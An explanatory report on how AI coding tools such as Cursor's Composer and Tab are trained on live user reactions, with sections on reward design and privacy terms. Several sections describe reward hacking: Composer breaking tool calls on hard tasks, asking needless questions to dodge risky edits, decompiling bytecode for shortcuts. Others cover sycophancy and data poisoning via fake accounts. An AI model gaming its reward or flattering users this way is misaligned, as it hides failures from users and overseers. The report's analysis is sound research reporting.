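In the blind test on live users, Windsurf kept each person on the same model to see whether they came back to it. The count of lines accepted and retained therefore rises when people use the agent more, as well as when its code is better. To correct for this, Windsurf also measured the agent's share of all changes in the files it edited. If Cascade changes six lines of the invoice code and the developer changes two more in the same file, Cascade's share is 75%, however often the developer uses it.

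Windsurf reported that SWE-1 came close to the best models on these measures, and said this was unsurprising because it had fitted the model so closely to Cascade. The tests are decent evidence that Windsurf's users found the model useful. But neither measure would detect a wrong date fix that a developer had accepted, or show what the model had trained on.

### Cognition's "real-world tasks"

Teo and colleagues say Cognition "manually created" the dataset for SWE-1.5 to mirror the tasks and programming languages it saw in Devin and Windsurf. Senior engineers and maintainers of open-source projects helped design the training environments. To match customers' work, Cognition would need to know something like what share of requests are bug fixes and what share involve Python. An engineer could then write a similar training task, such as fixing an invented date bug, in a project no customer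 had opened.

Cognition also tuned SWE-1.5 on "real-world internal dogfooding", its own staff's use of the model in their work. It released beta versions under the name Falcon Alpha and monitored their performance. The performance data may well have come from customers' use, but Teo and colleagues don't say that Cognition used it as rewards in training.

Cognition gave an early version of SWE-1.6 to a small group of users to collect feedback "for tuning model behavior", according to Baronio and colleagues. This is Cognition's most direct link between users and training, but it is unclear how the company used the feedback. It could have used people's reactions as rewards, or its engineers could have read the complaints and changed the training themselves. The penalty that Choudhury and colleagues added for long attempts was the second kind of change, and the training system can calculate it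 without user data.

Baronio and colleagues also thank five contractors for their work on data and tools. The researchers checked that no training task used a repository from SWE-Bench Pro, but they don't say whether the training repositories were public or belonged to customers.

Cognition's broadest claim is in the SWE-Check post, where Feng and colleagues say that everything in the training run came from the production environment or "feedback from real users". Their examples come from internal trials.

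According to ConductAtlas's summary, the terms for Devin let Cognition train on user data by default, and paying customers can opt out. ConductAtlas also records that an administrator makes that choice on the Teams plan. Cognition may train on customers' sessions, but it hasn't confirmed this in its accounts of these models, and the terms and the phrase "real-world tasks" aren't enough to establish it.

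### Synthetic tasks and text hints in Composer 2.5

Cursor increased the number of synthetic tasks 25-fold for Composer 2.5 because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. If every attempt at a problem scores 1, no score differs from the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the scores. Cursor therefore selected and created harder tasks as training went on.

One kind of task begins with a working codebase that has many tests. An agent deletes a feature, such as the time-zone conversion in the invoice project, but leaves the rest of the program working. Composer then has to rebuild the feature. The tests that covered it provide the reward, so nobody has to report a bug or accept an edit.

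Cursor had to monitor training more closely at this scale. On one task, Composer decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface instead of working out the solution. Cursor found this and similar shortcuts with agent-based monitoring tools.

Cursor says its synthetic tasks are "grounded in real codebases", but it doesn't say whose. The codebases could be public repositories. The figure of 25 times also doesn't show how much of the training was synthetic. If synthetic tasks made up 1% of Composer 2's tasks and Cursor kept the number of other tasks the same, they would make up about 20% of Composer 2.5's. If they made up 20% of Composer 2's, the share would rise to about 86%.

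Cursor's other new method corrects individual mistakes. Suppose the agent fixing the invoice dates calls a tool, `find_file`, that doesn't exist. It gets an error, tries another tool and eventually fixes the bug. The reward for the whole attempt is high, so ordinary RL barely discourages one bad call among hundreds.

With text hints, Cursor goes back to the point of the error and inserts a short reminder that lists the available tools. It then compares the model's probabilities for its next action with and without the reminder. In an invented example, they might be:

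| Next action | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Call `find_file`, which doesn't exist | 60% | 5% |
| Call `grep`, which does | 30% | 90% |
| Anything else | 10% | 5% |

The model with the hint acts as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, for that turn only. Cursor calls the measure of the gap a KL loss and doesn't print the formula, but a common version is:

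L = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

p(a) is the student's probability for action a, and q(a) is the teacher's. In the example, L is about 1.23. If training changed the student's probabilities to 20%, 70% and 10%, L would fall to about 0.17. It would reach zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. After training, the model should choose `grep` without the reminder.

This is a form of distillation in which the model learns from itself, so it doesn't require a rival's output. It doesn't require a user either, because the error message shows where the mistake was. Cursor also used hints for coding style and communication, though it doesn't report how much they improved the model or who wrote them. Hints could also come from users. The developer's complaint about the settings file would make a good one, but Cursor hasn't said that it uses complaints this way.

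Composer 2.5 is good evidence that a company can do a lot of agent training without customers' sessions, but synthetic tasks lack the person who asks for the work and judges the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the user is the hardest part of a session to simulate, and this is Cursor's main argument for learning from live sessions.

### What the companies have and haven't said

| Company | Documented use of user sessions | Implied use | Denied use | Unknown |
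|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Users' responses as rewards for Tab and Composer; live product experiments | Code passing through the product as pretraining data, from Cassano's "Yeah" | Training on customer data with Privacy Mode on | Where the simulated RL tasks and the codebases for synthetic tasks came from |
| Windsurf | Blind live tests of SWE-1 against Claude | Editor use as a guide to SWE-1's training | Autocomplete content in generative models | Whether SWE-1 trained on Cascade sessions; whose sessions the benchmark used |
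| Cognition | Early users' feedback for tuning SWE-1.6 | Activity in Devin and Windsurf as the pattern for SWE-1.5's tasks | Training on data from paying customers who opt out | Whether customers' sessions became tasks, demonstrations or rewards |
| Zed | Storage of conversations that users choose to rate | Rated conversations as a way to improve the product | Storing unrated conversations | Whether rated conversations train a model |

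## How Cursor updates Composer from live user responses

Of these companies, Cursor has said the most about training models on users' reactions. It did this first with its code-completion model, Tab, and later with its agent, Composer. In both cases, Cursor has to assign a reward to each reaction, and a small mistake in those rewards can teach the model to avoid work instead of doing it well.

### Teaching Tab when to stay silent

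Tab runs every time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, so it has many chances to interrupt. Often there isn't enough information to guess what the developer will do next, so it is best to suggest nothing.

One remedy is to filter the suggestions with a second model. In their September 2025 post on Tab, Jackson and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot, a rival tool in which the programmer Parth Thakkar found such a filter in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

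To illustrate, Jackson and colleagues give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

With a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, a suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.35 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The average is zero at 25%, so a model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is higher than that. Cursor could raise the threshold to 40% by changing the rewards to 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection.

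Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance that Tab will jump to another place in the code and suggest more there. Tab has to learn to estimate from the code how likely the user is to accept a suggestion, because Cursor doesn't give it that probability.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. That is a benefit if the accepted suggestions were as useful as the old ones, but Cursor doesn't report the size of the accepted suggestions or the original acceptance rate.

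### The update rule

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a standard RL method. In one line, the update is:

θ_new = θ + η × E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and θ_new for the parameters after the update.
- s is the situation, such as the code on the screen and the position of the cursor.
- a is the model's action, here a suggestion or silence.
- π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s.
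- R(s, a) is the reward.
- ∇ log π(a | s, θ) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely.
- E is an average over the situations users are in and the actions the current model takes.
- η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

An accepted suggestion has a positive reward, so the update makes similar suggestions more likely in similar code, while a rejected one makes them less likely. Jackson and colleagues published the average in this formula for Tab, but Cursor hasn't published the exact rule for Composer, where the action would be a whole series of messages and tool calls.

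The average only works for actions that the current model took. Suppose an old checkpoint edited an unrelated settings file in 30% of invoice sessions, and one update cut this to 2%. The old logs would still contain many complaints about those edits. Training on them again would keep penalizing a mistake the model now rarely makes, and the model might eventually stop editing settings files even when asked. The old logs would also contain nothing about any new mistakes the update introduced.

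RL researchers call data from the current model "on-policy". Cursor can only get it by giving users the new checkpoint and observing how they respond. For Tab, deploying a checkpoint and collecting enough data for the next update took one and a half to two hours.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor described the same approach for Composer on 26 March 2026, a week after it launched Composer 2. By Jackson and colleagues' account, each cycle of what they call real-time RL goes like this:

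1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Cursor's servers turn the responses into rewards.
4. The training system calculates how to adjust all of the model's parameters and makes the change.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
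6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

All this takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new version of Composer four or five times a day. At that pace, it could have released about 180 checkpoints under one product name between the launches of Composer 1.5 and Composer 2. Cursor doesn't say how many it deployed. Some Hacker News commenters worried that a model that changes every few hours could behave inconsistently over a long project.

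Cursor also hasn't published the reward. Cassano told Sequoia Capital's podcast only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that fit this. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's changes still in the user's code after a fixed time. For the second, a language model reads the user's next messages and judges whether the user was satisfied. It treats moving on to another feature as a good sign and pasting in an error report as a bad one.

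In the invoice session, four of the seven lines the agent changed were still in place after one day, so the Keep Rate was 57%. A language model would probably classify "Why did you touch the settings?" as dissatisfaction, even though the date bug was fixed.

Heule and Katz use these measures to compare versions of the harness but don't say that Composer's reward includes them. ZenML's summary of a discussion among Cursor's team mentions other signals, such as whether a user switches models or stops using the product.

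### Why each update needs so much data

In simulated training, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task many times and compare each attempt's score with the average. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies part of Composer's training infrastructure, gave 16 and 128 attempts as examples on Sequoia Capital's podcast. A live user makes a request once and gets one answer. If that answer fails, Cursor can't easily tell whether the model did badly or the request was nearly impossible.

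Users' reactions are also erratic. Suppose 80% of a checkpoint's edits normally survive. In a sample of 100 edits, chance alone would typically move that figure by about 4 percentage points, enough to hide a one-point improvement. The typical shift falls to 0.4 points with 10,000 edits, which is why Cursor needs large batches. Reusing older data would be an easier way to fill them, but Jackson and colleagues warn that it would make the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that had already stopped helping.

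RLinf had the same problem when it reconstructed Tab's training. It had only one response per request, so it couldn't compare several responses to the same request. Instead, it used a method that limits the size of each update, and accepted noisier training. RLinf also didn't have enough real users, so another language model scored the responses. RLinf's 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, overtaking a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 6.5. The experiment suggests that a model can learn from one response per request, but it can't show that developers would prefer the result.

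Live training also wastes computing power because it stays almost fully on-policy, which Cassano said leaves the chips idle for long periods. In Composer's simulated training, the model can start new attempts while the training system is still processing earlier ones. Dzhulgakov said an update there took 5 to 15 minutes, so Cursor could make 20 to 60 of them during one live cycle.

Cursor teaches Composer reasoning and tool use in simulation before training it on live user responses, a stage Dzhulgakov called "the cherry on top". Bad attempts in simulation waste computing time but don't try customers' patience. Cassano also pointed out that people won't use a poor model, so Cursor would never collect the feedback needed to improve it.

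### The results for Composer 1.5

Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests, in which Cursor gives different users different versions of Composer and compares the outcomes. They don't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points, which makes a large difference for the second. The last two columns below show the difference using invented starting values.

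| Measure | Reported change | If relative | If in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% | 80% becomes 81.8% | 80% becomes 82.3% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | 10% becomes 9.7% | 10% becomes 6.9% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% | 60 seconds becomes 54 | Does not apply |

Cursor gives no starting values, sample sizes or confidence intervals. It also doesn't say how long the tests ran, how long an edit had to survive to count, or whether the figures describe one update or many. The percentages are more naturally read as relative changes, which would make the first two effects small. Reliably detecting a fall from 10% to 9.7%, for example, would take roughly 140,000 sessions for each version. A product as popular as Cursor could well have that many, but readers can't check without the sample sizes.

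The first two measures also look very similar to what Cursor rewards. If they are the same, the results mainly show that training changed the numbers it was meant to change. A measure outside the reward, such as how many bugs developers later found in the code, would be better evidence.

The results still have some value because all three measures improved together, and live tests on working developers are closer to real use than benchmarks are. Cassano confirmed after the launch of Composer 2 that Cursor was still training on live responses, but Cursor doesn't appear to have published similar figures for Composer 2 or 2.5. It's unclear whether this training has continued since SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build.

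### Two ways Composer cheated

Giving Tab a reward of zero when it makes no suggestion works as Cursor intended. Composer, however, has a task to finish, and Jackson and colleagues describe two ways it learned to get a reward of zero without finishing it.

The first was a broken tool call. Cursor originally discarded every example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer could avoid a penalty by making a broken call. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. An honest attempt gets an average reward of −0.6, while a broken call gets no penalty because it never enters the training data.

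The update rule explains how broken calls could become more common. On hard tasks, most genuine attempts failed, and training made them less likely. Nothing made broken calls less likely, so their share of the model's behavior grew. Cursor says Composer broke the calls "deliberately". The evidence is that the errors turned up on tasks the model was likely to fail, which could happen without the model having a plan.

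Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, so an honest attempt, which would earn −0.6, would be better.

The second trick was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It therefore learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. The reward didn't discourage asking too many questions, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply.

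A made-up example shows how this could look like progress. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 are easy and 90% of their edits survive, while 40 are risky and 50% of their edits survive. If Composer edits the code every time, 74 of its 100 edits survive. If it asks a question instead of editing on half of the risky requests, 64 of its 80 edits survive. The survival rate rises from 74% to 80%, but users have ten fewer lasting edits, at least until they answer the questions.

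Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then adjusted the reward until the rate was stable. It doesn't explain the adjustment. It also doesn't report the editing rate alongside the A/B results for Composer 1.5, so readers can't rule out that some of the improvement in surviving edits came from Composer attempting fewer difficult edits.

There may be no single correct rate at which an agent should ask questions. In the conference talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) said that users differ on when an agent should push back and when it should trust them. Cursor tests for this, but a model that had nearly stopped editing would score very well on the test for needless edits in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

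### Do real users make cheating harder?

Cursor concedes that live training gives the model more to exploit, because a flaw in collecting the data, converting it into signals or calculating the reward can become a loophole. But it argues that cheating is "harder for the model to get away with". A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users complain or undo the changes when their work isn't done. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

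That last point is true, but it assumes that the reward reflects users' reactions, which is in doubt. Cursor's own examples only partly support the argument. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those sessions, so the model wasn't trained on their reactions. The needless questions may have annoyed users too, yet the reward still favoured them, and engineers caught the problem by watching a different number. In both cases, users supplied useful evidence that the reward didn't capture.

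The argument works best for failures that users see quickly. If Composer fails to fix a wrong date in an invoice export, the developer will send the error back within minutes. The model can't keep getting much reward for that kind of failure, provided that Cursor counts the complaint.

It works much less well for hidden defects. Composer could fix the invoice by adding one day to every date. The export would look right to the developer, who would keep the edit and move on to the next feature. Months later, a customer in another time zone might find dates that are a day late. By then the bad fix would have earned a high reward, and Composer may have made similar fixes elsewhere.

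A five-hour cycle makes it harder to learn from problems that appear late. Composer's users usually give feedback within an hour of an edit, which suits a system that needs fresh data. But if a bug appears three weeks later, Cursor has long since replaced the checkpoint that wrote it. Cursor could wait longer for better evidence, but then the data would no longer come from the current model. The company expects to face a similar choice anyway, because agents are taking on longer tasks and users will check on them less often. It hopes that feedback will be clearer when people judge a finished piece of work. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it worked out the right settings, and would have to lengthen it again later.

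Developers also sometimes accept code they know is imperfect because, as one Hacker News commenter pointed out, editing it would take more effort. Training on those choices would favour code that is just good enough to leave alone. Another commenter suggested following code into production to see whether it survived review and how many incidents it caused. That would be a better signal, but companies would have to share much more about their software, and the commenter expected them to object strongly.

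Users may also be checking the code less. Citing Cursor's usage data, Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the share of developers letting agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Some of these developers may still review the code before it goes live, but the top 1% of users generate 30,000 to 40,000 lines a week, or 750 to 1,000 an hour over a 40-hour week, which is more than anyone can read carefully. An edit may stay in such a codebase only because nobody looked at it.

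In the same data, the median user generates about 700 lines a week, and someone in the top 1% generates about 50 times as much. If Cursor weights every edit equally, the heaviest users, who have the least time to read the code, would have the most influence over Composer. Cursor hasn't said whether it limits how much any one user contributes.

### Flattery and manipulation

A model can also raise its reward by making the user feel good about the work. It might say a bug is completely fixed after running only one test, or praise a poor design because the user suggested it. A user who believes the message has no reason to complain, so a language model that checks the conversation for dissatisfaction will find none.

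According to ZenML, Cursor's team discussed the weaknesses of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in connection with OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Such ratings come only from users who choose to give them, and they may not show whether the task succeeded. Robinson says that Cursor collects these ratings and sorts them to find Composer's weaknesses, but he doesn't say that they are used in real-time RL.

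Checking whether code survives is a better defence against flattery, because flattery alone won't keep bad code in a project once it visibly breaks. ZenML's summary also mentions reward models that have access to what the user did after receiving a suggestion. In the invoice session, such a model could detect that the developer thanked Composer and then rewrote two of its lines, but it would not detect a defect that the developer missed. Cursor doesn't appear to have published any measurement of flattery in Composer, so there is no good evidence about how common it is.

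Users could also try to manipulate the model. A Hacker News commenter imagined a group of accounts that always accept code containing a malicious library, until Composer starts recommending it to everyone. No one has reported this happening. Large batches should dilute the influence of a few hostile accounts on common tasks, but they offer less protection on rare ones. If only 20 sessions in a batch involve some obscure file format, 15 fake ones would dominate what the model learns about it.

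Jackson and colleagues at Cursor say they are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, since live training can learn from the people who use the model. A company might get a model that follows its conventions well, but that model would be trained on a much smaller pool of user reactions, so one team's bad habits would influence it more.

### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

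Cursor stopped each trick by changing the reward or the data used to calculate it. This is enough if the model learned only the trick. It would be more worrying if training also taught the model a more general habit, such as concealing failure whenever that is to its advantage. An agent with that habit might misreport its test results or weaken a check that blocked it, even where Cursor's reward had no flaw.

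Nobody appears to have shown this for Composer. The two tricks from live training each raised the reward for the task at hand. So did the shortcuts that Cursor found during Composer 2.5's simulated training, such as recovering a deleted function's details from a leftover cache. Robinson describes similar behavior during training for a newer model, in which agents searched a project's saved history for the answer. These cases show that Composer models repeatedly find loopholes, but none shows a model deceiving users or working against its developers more broadly.

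But Cursor's published accounts don't describe a test that would detect such a change. Cursor monitors for odd behaviour during training, and its other tests mostly concern the quality of the work. If broader misbehaviour had increased after the model learned to break its tool calls, the repair could have removed the broken calls but not the other misbehaviour.

Cursor is well placed to test whether cheating spreads from one task to others, because it produces a new checkpoint every few hours. It could take one checkpoint from before a trick appeared, one from when the trick was most common, and one from after the reward was fixed, and give all three the same tasks, such as reporting honestly on a failed test or following a security rule that slows the job. If the second checkpoint behaved worse than the first, the cheating had probably spread. If the third was no better than the second,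 fixing the reward had not been enough to undo it.

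## Privacy modes, retention settings and consent to training

Live training works only if users let the company keep their sessions and train on them. Cursor users control that permission with one setting, Privacy Mode. Other coding tools have similar settings, and users can easily assume they do more than the companies promise.

Such a switch can blur four questions: whether the code leaves the developer's machine, whether the company stores it, who may read it, and whether the company may train a model on it. In the invoice example, the model runs on a server, so the tool has to send it the time-zone function. The company could keep a promise not to train on that function whether it deletes the code as soon as the model replies, keeps it for a month to look for abuse, or keeps it for years where its engineers can open it.

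### What the current terms allow

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) gave users of its Copilot assistant 30 days' notice that it would start training on data from individual plans. That March, Zed wrote into its contract that it would not train on user data by default. The terms given for Cursor come from its help page *Privacy and data* and from a version of its data-use page that ConductAtlas dates to 3 September 2026. The entries for Windsurf and Devin are the least well supported, because they rely on the undated and second-hand terms described earlier.

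| | Cursor | Windsurf and Devin | GitHub Copilot | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does code leave the machine? | Yes, through Cursor's servers, even with the user's own API key | Yes | Yes, as prompts and code context | Yes, unless the user runs a local model |
| Does the company store it? | Yes with Privacy Mode off; temporary caches with it on | Not by default on Windsurf's team and enterprise plans | On individual plans, it collects prompts, outputs and snippets unless the user opts out | Only if the user shares feedback or opts in to training |
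| Who may read it? | Model providers process it; flagged content can go to investigators | Unclear | GitHub may share it with affiliates, including Microsoft | The model provider processes it; Zed reviews shared feedback |
| May it train models? | Only with Privacy Mode off | Devin: yes, unless a paying customer opts out. Windsurf autocomplete: never generative models | On individual plans, unless the user opts out | Only if the user opts in and the code is open source |
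| Default by plan | Free and Pro users choose; Privacy Mode is on for Enterprise | An administrator decides for Devin Teams | Training on for Free, Pro and Pro+; off for Business and Enterprise | Training off |
| Dated changes in 2026 | June and July: new wording on providers' retention | None established | 24 April: training on individual plans began | 2 March: new terms took effect |
| Exceptions | Abuse review, feedback, the user's own API keys | Cognition uses data about feature use to improve its services | No training on private repositories as stored on GitHub | Some providers keep data for safety review |

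Cursor's help page is inconsistent about whether Privacy Mode is on by default for its Teams plan. According to one passage, it is on by default for all team members, but another mentions only Enterprise teams. Administrators on either plan who want to be sure it is on can enforce it.

Cursor has also used the name "Privacy Mode" for different promises about storage. According to a support email posted in a Cursor forum thread, *Sharing code in new privacy mode*, Cursor never stored code under the legacy version but could store some temporarily under the newer one to run its features. Neither version allowed training. Cursor removed the legacy option in June 2026, according to ConductAtlas, so customers who had relied on it no longer had a promise that Cursor wouldn't store their code.

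Some features need that storage. To search a codebase by meaning, Cursor uploads it in small chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In a version of its data-use page from before July 2026, Cursor said that it did not keep the readable code after each request but might keep the embeddings and file names. It also caches encrypted files, with keys that exist on its servers only during a request.

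Even zero data retention has exceptions. With Privacy Mode on, a provider can still run automatic checks for abuse and store whatever they flag. Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs from its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5, for at least 30 days. It has a serious reason, since a provider that keeps nothing will struggle to investigate an attack spread over many requests. Zed says it can't opt its customers out of this and that using their own API key doesn't help, though the data still can't be used for training. Cursor leaves models with such rules off until an administrator approves them.

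Feedback can be another exception. According to ConductAtlas, Cursor's privacy policy says the company may analyse content that a user reports as feedback, even if it wouldn't otherwise train on that content. A developer who clicks a thumbs-down button may not realise that doing so can share the conversation.

### Whole repositories in the Grok Build uploads

The four questions can have very different answers for the same tool, as they did in July 2026 for SpaceXAI's command-line coding agent, Grok Build. Months later, SpaceX gave the same name to Cursor's editor. For *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher cereblab routed the agent's traffic through a proxy and recorded it.

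Grok Build sent data through two channels. One sent the model the conversation and any file the agent had opened, including an unredacted test file of fake passwords. The other sent data to a Google Cloud storage bucket named `grok-code-session-traces`. On a 12-gigabyte project of random files that the agent never read, the model channel carried 192 KB and the storage channel 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much. The upload was still running when cereblab stopped recording.

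To see what the uploads contained, cereblab planted a file with a unique marker in a real project and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build uploaded the project as a git bundle, a single file from which anyone can rebuild a project and its saved history. When cereblab rebuilt the project, it found the marker, all 47 files and four saved versions. A second project gave the same result. Uploading the history matters because it still contains any password that a developer committed and later deleted.

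Grok Build uploaded the repository even though "Improve the model" was off. That switch controlled training, and the settings Grok Build received from SpaceXAI's server still had uploads turned on. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that the company had advertised that "nothing from your codebase" reached its servers during a session. That claim could not be true of any tool that relies on a remote model.

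cereblab was careful to say that none of this proved SpaceXAI had trained on the code. The measurements answer the first two questions and leave the other two open. They also show that a coding agent doesn't need to collect whole projects, since Claude Code and Codex sent no such bundle in cereblab's comparison.

These uploads are hard to spot. cereblab, which checked more closely than most customers would have, at first wrongly concluded that the large ones had failed. It had measured the network use of Grok Build's main process, which was under 1 MB, but a separate process could do the uploading.

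### SpaceXAI's response and the promised deletion

The uploads stopped on 13 July, when SpaceXAI changed a setting on its server. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that cereblab ran the same version of the tool six more times and saw no uploads. A later version still contained the upload code, so at that point the company could have turned uploads back on without an update.

SpaceXAI said it had never kept code or traces from customers with zero data retention, and it pointed everyone else to a `/privacy` command. cereblab tested the command and found that it controls what the company keeps but doesn't limit what the tool sends. Elon Musk then promised that all user data already uploaded would be "completely and utterly deleted".

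Nobody appears to have verified the deletion. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), it was unclear how customers could check it independently, or whether anyone had accessed the files before they were deleted. In a 14 July update, cereblab said the deletion had not yet been confirmed as complete. Because deleting a file doesn't show that nobody read it first, customers whose projects contained passwords had to replace those passwords whether or not the deletion was complete.

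SpaceXAI also published Grok Build's source code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found remnants of the upload system, including a function that now only returns an error. Outsiders can use the code to check what the tool sends, but not what a server has kept.

In the same announcement, which Willison quotes, SpaceXAI said it had respected users' choice when they disabled data upload. cereblab found no setting that disabled upload. SpaceXAI's statement could be true of some other control, but people who turned off "Improve the model" very likely thought they had already disabled upload.

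### The complaint about Origin

Cursor faced a milder complaint in August, three days after SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. Cursor had launched Origin, which hosts whole code projects as GitHub does. Constantin (2026) objected in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had turned Origin on for paid plans without saying how it would handle the data.

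Cursor's announcement, *Origin Code Hosting* (2026), supports both parts of the complaint. Cursor released Origin to all paid plans except enterprise organisations whose administrators opted out, and the post has no data terms. But users had to create a project or pick one from GitHub before Origin held any code, and they could disconnect it later. The service was therefore "on by default" in the sense that it was available, but Cursor didn't copy everyone's projects the way Grok Build had.

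The missing terms are the more serious problem because a hosting service has to store code. Promises written for requests that only pass through a service don't cover how long it keeps a deleted project or which employees may open one. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may also train on "codebase data", which could include a hosted project. GitHub, by contrast, states explicitly that it may train on snippets that Copilot handles while a developer works in a private repository, but not on the repository as stored.

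Cursor doesn't appear to have published a correction or a similar rule for Origin. Its general promise not to train on code when Privacy Mode is on probably applies there too. But Cursor treats another product, Grok Bot, as separate from the editor on its help page, with "its own data flows", so customers can't be sure the promise covers every product.

### Who can agree to training

Privacy settings are tied to an account, but the account holder often doesn't own the code submitted through it. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, users guarantee that they have all the rights and permissions Cursor needs to process what they submit. This puts the legal risk on the user, but doesn't give Cursor the owner's permission if the user never had it.

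Suppose the developer fixes the company's invoice bug from a personal Pro account with Privacy Mode off. Even if the employer has an Enterprise plan that forces Privacy Mode on, that setting applies only to people working under the plan. The developer has agreed to training on code that the employer owns, probably without the authority to agree. The same problem can arise when a developer uses an individual Copilot plan instead of the employer's business plan.

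Employers can require staff to use privacy modes. *Cursor*, guidance from the UK's environment department (Defra), bars staff from using Cursor for government work without Privacy Mode. But an employer can enforce such a rule only if it knows which accounts its staff use.

If a contractor maintains a client's invoice system, the client may never learn which editor the contractor uses. Their contract may also forbid sharing the code with outsiders. Privacy Mode wouldn't prevent that sharing, because the code still leaves the contractor's machine.

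The people named in session data have the least say in how it is used. A sample invoice contains a customer's name and address, and a project's history usually contains the names and email addresses of everyone who worked on it. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) records that Cursor's terms of June 2025 forbid users from sending prompts that contain personal data. Developers will find this rule hard to follow when an agent chooses which files to read, because someone who asks it only to fix dates may not know that it opened a real customer's invoice.

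### Data-protection law and default-on collection

The main European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the very similar UK law cover information about identifiable people. They don't cover source code as such, so a company that wants to protect its code has to rely on copyright, confidentiality and contracts.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, and two are most relevant to training. The first is consent, which must be informed, specific and freely given through a clear action, so leaving a pre-ticked box ticked doesn't count. The second is legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent. The company must have a real interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it. People can object to their data being used on this basis.

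GitHub relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for training by default in Europe and the UK. The balance between GitHub's interests and people's privacy rights is easier to defend for Copilot users, who can see the announcement and opt out, than for someone else whose name appears in a test file. That person also has the right to object, but first has to find out that their data is being used. Some newer laws require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these summaries don't let anyone block the use of personal data.

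The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. When an employer uses Cursor to fix its invoicing code, the employer is normally the controller and Cursor the processor. If Cursor then trains its own model on the session, it is using the data for its own purpose and takes on a controller's duties.

Data protection law normally requires a contract between whoever is responsible for personal data and a provider that processes it for them. Cursor offers a data processing agreement for Teams and Enterprise plans, but not for individual plans. A freelancer who handles a client's customer records on a Pro plan may therefore lack the required contract, even with Privacy Mode on.

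The practical argument for collecting data by default is that few people change default settings. Live RL needs large batches, and an opt-in scheme might never fill them. Under Zed's rule, for instance, a company would never get code from a bank's private systems, even if the bank's developers were willing to share it. Everyone who uses the model benefits from the data, and a company can reduce the harm of collecting it. GitHub says it filters out sensitive data, and it kept the choices of users who had opted out of data collection before the change.

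Not opting out is weak evidence of what users want, and much of the harm happens before they notice the change. GitHub stops collecting a user's data only when they opt out, so someone who first heard of the change in late July had already contributed three months of work. Employers and clients may have had no chance to object.

Cursor asks new users whether it may train on their data, and its terms rule out training without their explicit agreement. That is fairer than collecting by default, but only if people understand the question. Martisiute (2026), in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, says she allowed training by accident. Hers is a single case, and she was writing for a company that sells privacy services. Still, Cursor could easily fix the problem by offering a plainly worded choice with neither answer selected in advance, and it would lose only the data of people who hadn't meant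 to share it.

### What deletion can't undo

Deleting a stored session stops the company from training on it again but doesn't reverse training that has already happened. Composer's updates blend many sessions together, so no separate part of the model comes from one user's sessions.

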